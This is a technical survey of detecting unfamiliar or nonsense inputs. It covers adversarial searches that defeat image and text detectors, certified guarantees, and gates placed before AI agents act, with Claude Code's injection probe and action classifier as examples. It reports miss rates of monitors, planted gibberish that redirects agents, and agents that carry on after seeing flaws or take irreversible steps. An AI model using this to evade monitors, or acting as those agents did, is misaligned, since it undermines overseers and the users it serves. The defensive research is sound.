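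A network trained on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks was tested on dogs. It had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, so its hidden states for the two overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. The opposite error, flagging familiar images as unfamiliar, occurs with ImageNet photographs that show several objects. Classifiers spread their predictions across several labels for these photographs, and uncertainty scores separated them from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

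Modelling the probability of the input doesn't solve the problem, because a more accurate model can be worse at detection. In an example from Li and colleagues, normal values have a mean of 0 and abnormal ones a mean of 2, both with a variance of 1. An exact model of the normal data flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model with a mean far below 0 flags the highest values, which gives 0.92. The wrong model detects better because abnormal values happen to be high, but nobody could know this from normal data alone.

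An extra "other" category worked only for inputs similar to its training examples. One network learned to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other" but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice.

The researchers also tested BART, a language model trained on MNLI to judge whether one sentence implies another. Thresholds on uncertainty scores that accepted 95% of MNLI examples also accepted over 95% of examples from SNLI and over 92% from QNLI, two other datasets. The SNLI result is less serious than it looks, because SNLI poses the same task and a good model should be able to handle it. Li and colleagues stress that developers must decide whether a model should cope with unfamiliar inputs or flag them.

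The best reply to their critique is that a score can be useful without measuring unfamiliarity directly, if the two are usually correlated in the inputs a detector receives. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data has favourable properties that the pessimistic theorems don't assume. Accidental gibberish is probably a favourable case, because it differs from ordinary text more than dogs differ from cats, and a language model's pretraining covers far more than three categories. With the original RoBERTa, for example, the Mahalanobis distance separated discussion posts almost perfectly from seven other kinds of text. But this reply doesn't extend to inputs found by search, because a search can target inputs whose scores don't reflect how unfamiliar they are.

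### How easily a search fools image detectors

The difference can be large for meaningless images. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) started from images of random noise and searched a limited region around each one for the version that a detector rated most normal. None of the regions contained a training or test image. The table shows AUROCs for separating the noise from CIFAR-10 photographs.

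| Detector | Random noise | Noise after search |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.968 | 0.000 |
| ODIN | 0.988 | 0.000 |
| Mahalanobis | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.988 | 0.000 |
| Adversarial confidence enhanced training | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Certified Certain Uncertainty | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to have low confidence on a large collection of other photographs, gave no protection here. Adversarial confidence enhanced training, the method of Hein and colleagues, gave almost complete protection. For this test, Meinke and Hein used it with photographs from the same collection, altered to raise the classifier's confidence, instead of with noise. Meinke and Hein's own method, Certified Certain Uncertainty, comes with a proof for these regions.

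Changes that evade a detector can be almost invisible in real photographs. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, altered each colour value in CIFAR-100 photographs by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. This lowered the AUROC of outlier exposure from 0.924 to 0.110.

Distance scores are also vulnerable. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) reports results for the relative Mahalanobis distance with a vision transformer on nine unfamiliar datasets. The results ranged from 0.19 to 0.69 when the attack altered only unfamiliar images, and were at most 0.11 when it altered familiar ones too. According to *HALO* (2025), even an attack designed for softmax scores significantly reduced this distance's AUROC.

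A detector that fails to recognise an attack can still make the attack harder to carry out. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tests a score based on how stable a classifier's decision is under small disturbances. The score's AUROC was 0.80 against altered images from an attack that ignored the detector, but 0.09 against an attack designed to evade it. However, only 6% of the attacks designed to evade the detector changed the classifier's label. The paper did not test stronger attacks, which might more often evade the detector and change the label.

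### How a robust detector could become a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that detecting manipulated inputs and classifying them correctly are closely linked tasks. The proof works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including the number of tokens in which two texts of equal length differ.

Take a classifier of film reviews that can also reject its input. Suppose it labels a certain review correctly and is robust to four substitutions. That means that for any version of the review with up to four changed tokens, it either gives the right label or rejects. One can use it to build a classifier that gives the right label after up to two substitutions:

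1. Run the original system on the altered review. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects, try every text that differs from the altered review in at most two tokens until the system accepts one, and use the label it gives.

The search in step 2 always succeeds, because the unaltered review is within two substitutions of the altered one and the system accepts it. The search may find another text first, but that text is also within two substitutions of the altered review, so it is at most four from the original. If the system accepts a text that close to the original, the label must be right.

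The new classifier is impractical because step 2 could require about 480 billion tries for a 20-token review with GPT-2's vocabulary. But it needs no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr argues that data, rather than computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers. A claim of robust detection at some distance therefore deserves as much suspicion as a claim of robust classification at half that distance.

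He applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One detector's results implied 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks where the best classifier reached 30%. The results were this high mainly because most researchers had tested their detectors only on attacks that didn't adapt to the detector. Stronger attacks later broke many of these detectors.

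The theorem concerns altered versions of normal inputs, which have a correct label. Gibberish has none, so a system could reject all of it without being able to classify anything robustly. The proof therefore does not establish whether robust detection of nonsense is much easier than robust classification.

### Guarantees within a fixed distance

A failed attack doesn't prove that a detector is safe, because a better search might succeed. A certificate is a proof that covers every input within a stated distance of a given one.

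Bitterwolf and colleagues compute certificates with interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest values that each unit in a network could take. Suppose a unit computes 2*a* − 3*b*, where *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.2, and each may change by up to 0.01. The unit's lowest value is 2 × 0.49 − 3 × 0.21 = 0.35, and its highest is 2 × 0.51 − 3 × 0.19 = 0.45. Repeating this through all the layers gives limits on the gaps between logits, and therefore an upper limit on confidence. Their training method, GOOD, lowers this confidence limit for unfamiliar images. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with GOOD was guaranteed to give no category more than 22.7% confidence on any image within 0.01 of the photograph.

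The bounds become loose in deep networks, so GOOD needs a fairly shallow one. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid this with ProoD, which adds a small certified network to an ordinary classifier. The small network estimates *q*, the probability that an image is of a familiar kind. For *K* categories, the combined probability of label *y* is

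p(y|x) = q(x) · p_c(y|x) + (1 − q(x))/K

where p_c is the ordinary classifier's probability. If the certificate shows that *q* is at most 0.2 throughout a region and there are ten categories, the confidence there can't exceed 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28, even if an attack makes the ordinary classifier completely certain.

In the table, the radius is the largest permitted change to each colour value. The guaranteed AUROC holds even if every unfamiliar image has been altered in the worst possible way within that radius. The accuracy of an ordinary classifier from the same study is in brackets.

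| Method | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Radius | Accuracy | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 96.3% (95.5%) | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| GOOD | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 90.1% (90.1%) | 0.856 | 0.423 |
| ProoD | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.01 | 95.0% (95.0%) | 0.983 | 0.533 |
| ProoD | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.01 | 77.2% (77.4%) | 0.915 | 0.197 |
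| ProoD | Nine types of animal | Flowers | 0.01 | 97.3% (96.3%) | 0.969 | 0.575 |

Certifying low confidence on unfamiliar images thus barely reduces accuracy, while certifying correct labels for altered familiar images reduces it much more. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite a classifier with the latter guarantee, for changes of up to 2/255 (about 0.008), that reached only 71.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This supports the idea that robustly rejecting nonsense is easier than correctly labeling a manipulated input.

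But most of the guarantees are weak. Meinke and colleagues report that no method they tested, including ProoD, could give a useful guarantee at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. A high guaranteed AUROC therefore doesn't ensure that a detector will stop a determined attacker at a practical threshold. The guarantees also cover only a small region around each unfamiliar image, whereas the searches that produced the 2014 fooling images had no such limit.

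Certified Certain Uncertainty models the density of familiar and background images and lowers the classifier's confidence where the background is more probable. This guarantees nearly uniform class probabilities far from the training data and in regions around random noise. The classifier's error rate was 5.8% on CIFAR-10 and 25.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 5.6% and 23.3% for an ordinary classifier. However, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the method gave no useful guarantee for unfamiliar photographs.

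Other certificates don't require special training. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) describes one that works with any network architecture. Its guarantee assumes a limit on the total size of the change to an image instead of a limit on the change to each colour value.

### What a certificate for text would have to cover

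Adaptive inputs have evaded both text filters and monitors that read a language model's activations, so guarantees would be valuable for text too. Tokens can't change by small amounts, so the natural way to limit changes to an input is by the number of tokens substituted. Even two substitutions in a string of 20 tokens produce about 480 billion variants. A guarantee might also have to cover insertions and deletions, which shift every later token.

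Interval bounds could cover many substitutions at once by using a range that contains the embeddings of all possible replacements. But that range would also contain many points that don't match any token, so the bounds would probably be too loose to be useful after a few layers.

An exact certificate is easy to compute for a very simple detector. Suppose a filter assigns each token a fixed surprise based on its overall frequency and flags a text if the average exceeds 6 nats. A string of 20 tokens at 10 nats each totals 200 nats. If the most common token has a surprise of 3 nats, each substitution lowers the total by at most 7 nats. After 11 substitutions the total is at least 123 nats, or 6.15 per token, so the filter will still flag the string.

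But this filter ignores word order, so it gives a scrambled sentence the same score as the original. Perplexity under a language model depends on order, but one substitution can change the surprisal of every later token, so a certificate has to bound the combined effect.

A limit on substitutions is also a poor fit for gibberish, because someone who only wants a string that passes the detector has no original text to stay close to. The search for LM Babel prompts could use any of 32,000 tokens in each of 20 positions, which allows about 10⁹⁰ strings. A certificate that allows two substitutions in any one of those strings would cover only about 200 billion of them.

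## Placing a detector before an agent acts

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools, so misreading a text can lead it to take a harmful action as well as give a bad answer. Suppose an agent has access to a user's email and files, and she asks it to summarise a supplier's report and send the summary to the finance team. Page three of the report contains 40 tokens of gibberish. A faulty file conversion may have produced them, or someone may have planted them to change what the agent does. A gate is a check that runs before the agent's answer or action takes effect and can stop, query or allow it.

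### What each check can see

A filter that scores only the user's prompt can't help here, because the prompt is a short, normal instruction and the agent hasn't opened the report yet.

A check on retrieved text runs when the agent opens the file. It can score the report in short windows so that the normal pages don't dilute the gibberish. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the programming agent Claude Code has a probe that scans files, web pages and other tool results for attempts to take over the agent, and adds a warning to suspicious text before the agent reads it. Gibberish with no recognisable instructions might not trigger the probe.

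A check on hidden states runs after the model has processed the text but before it writes anything. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such a check in *SCOPE* for services with a narrow purpose, such as a shop's assistant. They trained a linear classifier to separate supported requests from others, using the last token's hidden state at whichever layer worked best. In the supplier's report, the last token may come many pages after the gibberish, so that token's hidden state might contain little information about the gibberish.

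The last place to check for a problem is the proposed tool call, which here is the email. Claude Code has a second classifier that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files, so neither can lead it to approve a bad action. If the gibberish led the agent to send the report to an outside address, this classifier could block the email without seeing the gibberish. But if the agent misread a price and sent the wrong figure to the finance team, the tool call would look normal.

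### Which detectors have evidence behind them

The table shows how well four types of detector handle different inputs. A dash means that none of these studies measured the combination.

| Input | Model's confidence | Perplexity | Distance from familiar text | Trained classifier or filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled or partly random sentences | Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar: 29–58% caught | – | – | Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar: 95–99.8% caught after training on the same kinds |
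| Strings of random tokens | – | Cherepanova and Zou: high perplexity, but no detection rate | – | Eshra and colleagues: a provider's filter blocked 73% |
| Nonsense found by search | Kervadec and colleagues: higher than after normal prompts | Gemini evaluation: 69–75% caught | – | Kervadec and colleagues: distinguishable at every layer |
| Repeated tokens | – | Alon and Kamfonas: low perplexity, so missed | – | – |
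| Encoded text | – | Zychlinski and Kainan: no clear separation | – | – |
| Under-trained tokens | – | – | – | – |
| Fluent but unsupported requests | Li and colleagues: AUROC 0.47–0.91 | – | Li and colleagues: AUROC 0.67–1.00 | Li and colleagues: AUROC 0.96–1.00 |
| Harmless text in Swahili | – | – | MOOD: 98.4% wrongly flagged when combined with a safety classifier | MOOD: none wrongly flagged |

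The largest gap is in the distance column, which has no result for any kind of nonsense. The row for under-trained tokens is less worrying, because developers can find these tokens before release. The 73% for random strings is the share blocked by a safety filter, and it's unclear what the filter reacted to. That share fell to about 30% when Eshra and colleagues selected prompts that led to long responses.

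The linear classifier's high scores in *SCOPE* should also be interpreted cautiously, because its AUROC was only 0.45 in another of the paper's comparisons, which used closely related banking requests.

A perplexity filter with short windows is the best-supported detector for the supplier's report. Counting characters per token would help if the passage turned out to be encoded text.

### Why most flags are wrong

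Suppose a service handles a million requests, 100 of which contain abnormal text. A detector that catches 95% of the abnormal requests and wrongly flags 2% of the normal ones produces 95 correct flags and about 20,000 false alarms. Fewer than 0.5% of its flags are correct. Catching all 100 abnormal requests would barely change this share, but lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms, so about half of the flags would be correct.

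A detector with a good AUROC can still fail at the threshold chosen for it. In one of the *SCOPE* tests, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.84, but with a threshold set from normal text, it caught none of the unfamiliar inputs.

A slower second check can remove many false alarms. Claude Code's action classifier first gives a quick yes or no, then reasons step by step about the actions it flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% and the full system 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% on a small set of 52 real cases. If a second stage had the same effect on the detector above, about 940 false alarms and 84 correct flags would remain, so about 8% of flags would be correct.

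Even a 0.4% false-alarm rate adds up over a long session, as it does over a long document. If the errors are independent, 200 normal tool calls have a 55% chance of causing at least one false alarm.

The miss rate also depends heavily on the test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test that varied how risky the task was and how much an action could affect. Claude Code's auto mode blocked only 27 of 142 actions that went beyond the user's permission, and it also blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. These figures include actions that Claude Code allows without running the classifier, but the miss rate was still 70.3% among actions that should have reached it.

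### Setting a threshold from normal traffic

Developers can control the false-alarm rate without any abnormal examples by using conformal prediction. They score *n* normal passages that played no part in building the detector, then compare each new passage *x* with them:

p(x) = (1 + number of normal passages that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1)

The gate flags the passage if p(x) is at most α, the chosen false-alarm rate. With 999 normal passages and α = 0.01, it flags a passage if no more than nine of them score as high, since (1 + 9)/1000 = 0.01. If the new passage is also normal and comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. Its chance of being in the top ten is therefore 1%. (Ties can only lower this chance.)

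The method assumes that the new passage and the normal passages are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order wouldn't change their joint probability. It works with any score, including perplexity and distance, but it doesn't guarantee how many abnormal passages the gate catches.

A very low false-alarm rate requires a lot of normal text. With n normal passages, the smallest possible value of *p* is 1/(n + 1), so a gate with α = 0.01% can't flag anything until it has 9,999 passages. The guarantee also applies only to the average false-alarm rate over possible collections of normal passages, and a developer has only one collection. If scores are continuous, the true false-alarm rate for a given collection follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021, *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*). With 9,999 passages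 and a target of 0.01%, there is a 14% chance that the true rate is more than twice the target. With 99,999 passages, the chance is about 0.5%.

Bates and colleagues also describe a correction that makes the guarantee hold for, say, 90% of collections, but it makes the gate less sensitive because it raises *p*. With 1,000 normal examples, a *p* of 0.025 becomes about 0.038.

When a developer asks a language model to rate how suspicious a text is, the scores can also be too coarse for a conventional threshold to meet its target false-alarm rate. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked two models for the probability that an email was phishing. Claude Sonnet 4 used only 11 different values and GPT-4o used 10. With a target of wrongly flagging 1% of legitimate emails, a conventional threshold for Claude flagged 4.0% of them. The conformal threshold flagged 0.8%, but it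 caught 87.5% of unwanted emails, compared with 93.8% for the conventional threshold.

For GPT-4o, no available threshold gave a false-alarm rate close to 1%. The conformal method therefore used one that flagged 0.1% of legitimate emails and caught only 56.4% of unwanted ones. Averaging three randomly sampled ratings gave 105 different values and raised the share of unwanted emails caught to 73.2%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

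### When normal traffic changes

The guarantee fails if normal traffic drifts away from the text used to set the threshold. Bista and colleagues show that the false-alarm rate is then at most α + ε, where ε is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions (the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event). A gate with a target of 0.01% is therefore fragile, because a drift of 1% could raise its false-alarm rate to 1.01%, about a hundred times the target. Such a drift could occur if the user's company started working with a supplier who writes in another language.

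In one set of experiments, a BERT classifier's threshold was set on emails from one source so that it would wrongly flag 1% of legitimate emails. On emails from another source, it wrongly flagged 2.1%. Claude's rate stayed below 1% whichever of the two sources was used to set the threshold, so a change of source doesn't always push false alarms above the target.

The *SCOPE* experiments show a more extreme case. With thresholds set from normal text, the detectors rejected about 5% to 6% of new inputs from the same source. A language model then rephrased requests to a bank without changing what the customer wanted. The detector based on Mahalanobis distance rejected all the rephrased requests, and a linear classifier rejected 13%. A service that supported the original requests should have accepted the rephrased ones too.

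Changes to the model can have a similar effect. *ConformalGuard* recommends recomputing the scores and threshold after any change to the model or its instructions. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) analyses which guarantees still hold when the deployed model's settings differ from those used to choose the threshold.

A test updated after each input can warn of drift. Li and colleagues use one to show that a stream of inputs contains unsupported requests. Suppose a developer expects 5% of inputs to be flagged and wants to detect a rise to 20%. The test keeps a running product that starts at 1. Each flagged input multiplies it by 0.20/0.05 = 4, and each unflagged input multiplies it by 0.80/0.95 = 0.84. If the true rate never exceeds 5%, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, the level that triggers a warning. If the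 rate rises to 20%, the product typically reaches that level after about 20 inputs. The test responds to any lasting rise in flags, so someone then has to find out whether the cause is an attack or a new supplier.

### What to do about a flag

A gate doesn't have to block whatever it flags. The table shows five ways to handle the supplier's report.

| Response | What happens | Cost of a false alarm |
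|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | The agent says that part of page three is unreadable and asks for another copy | A few seconds of the user's time |
| Ignore the passage | The agent summarises the rest and mentions the gap | Missing information |
| Withdraw tools | The agent drafts the summary but can't send it | The user has to send it |
| Send to a person | A reviewer checks the passage first | A delay and a few minutes of work |
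| Stop | The agent abandons the task | The whole task |

The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on how much time each false alarm wastes and how much harm a missed problem could do. The detector that wrongly flags 2% of normal requests raises about 210 false alarms for every correct flag. If each flag prompts a question that takes ten seconds to answer, users spend about 35 minutes on unnecessary questions for each real problem caught. That may be worthwhile if the problem could leak a confidential report. If each flag instead blocks the task and each false alarm wastes an hour, users lose about 210 hours per correct flag, or about one hour at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. Sending every flag to a reviewer for two minutes would take about 670 hours in total at the 2% rate and 6.5 hours at the 0.01% rate.

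*ConformalGuard* matches the response to the strength of the evidence. It clears an email automatically if *p* is above 0.10, sends it to an analyst if *p* is between 0.01 and 0.10, and sends it to a specialist if *p* is between 0.005 and 0.01. If *p* is below 0.005, it blocks the email, but staff can reverse the block. If normal traffic doesn't change, it blocks at most 0.5% of legitimate emails on average.

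Claude Code limits the disruption from false alarms in another way. When the classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, so the agent can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the system escalates to the user, or ends the process if no user is available.

### Whether asking works

The calculation for questions assumes that users give useful answers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

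If users caught only 13.6% of the problems in the example, they would spend over four hours on false alarms for each problem they stopped, instead of 35 minutes. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects, and approving a command takes one click. A specific question about an unreadable passage may get more attention. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

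Agents can also decide when to ask, but they don't yet do so reliably. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version was safe to carry out, and the other had a flaw that should have made the agent refuse or ask. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. When the flaw appeared only during the task, the agent had seen it in a tool result and carried on in 74% of the failures. A question is useful only before an action that the agent can't undo, but seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory.

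Prompting alone doesn't seem to make agents good at asking for clarification. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Training helps more. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model for programming tasks that matched GPT-5's results while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. These studies all used readable requests, so they don't show whether an agent would ask about gibberish in a file.

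### How much delay a gate adds

Ganguly and colleagues added their detector T3 to vLLM, a program for running language models efficiently, and had it check the model's output every 20 tokens. This increased the running time by 1.5% for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000. The increase was small because the detector ran while the model was still generating. When they ran it after generation had finished, it took 60 to 155 milliseconds for batches of up to 64 texts.

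Neither test measured a detector that checks the input, which would add its full running time if the model had to wait for it. Computing perplexity with the model itself adds almost no time. Claude Code saves time by skipping the classifier for actions that only read files, and by running the slower second stage only on actions the first stage flags. The second stage can also reuse almost all of the first stage's computation, because only the final instruction differs.

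An agent can start work before all the checks have finished. It can read the supplier's report and draft the summary while a detector scores the text, as long as the software holds back the email until the result arrives.
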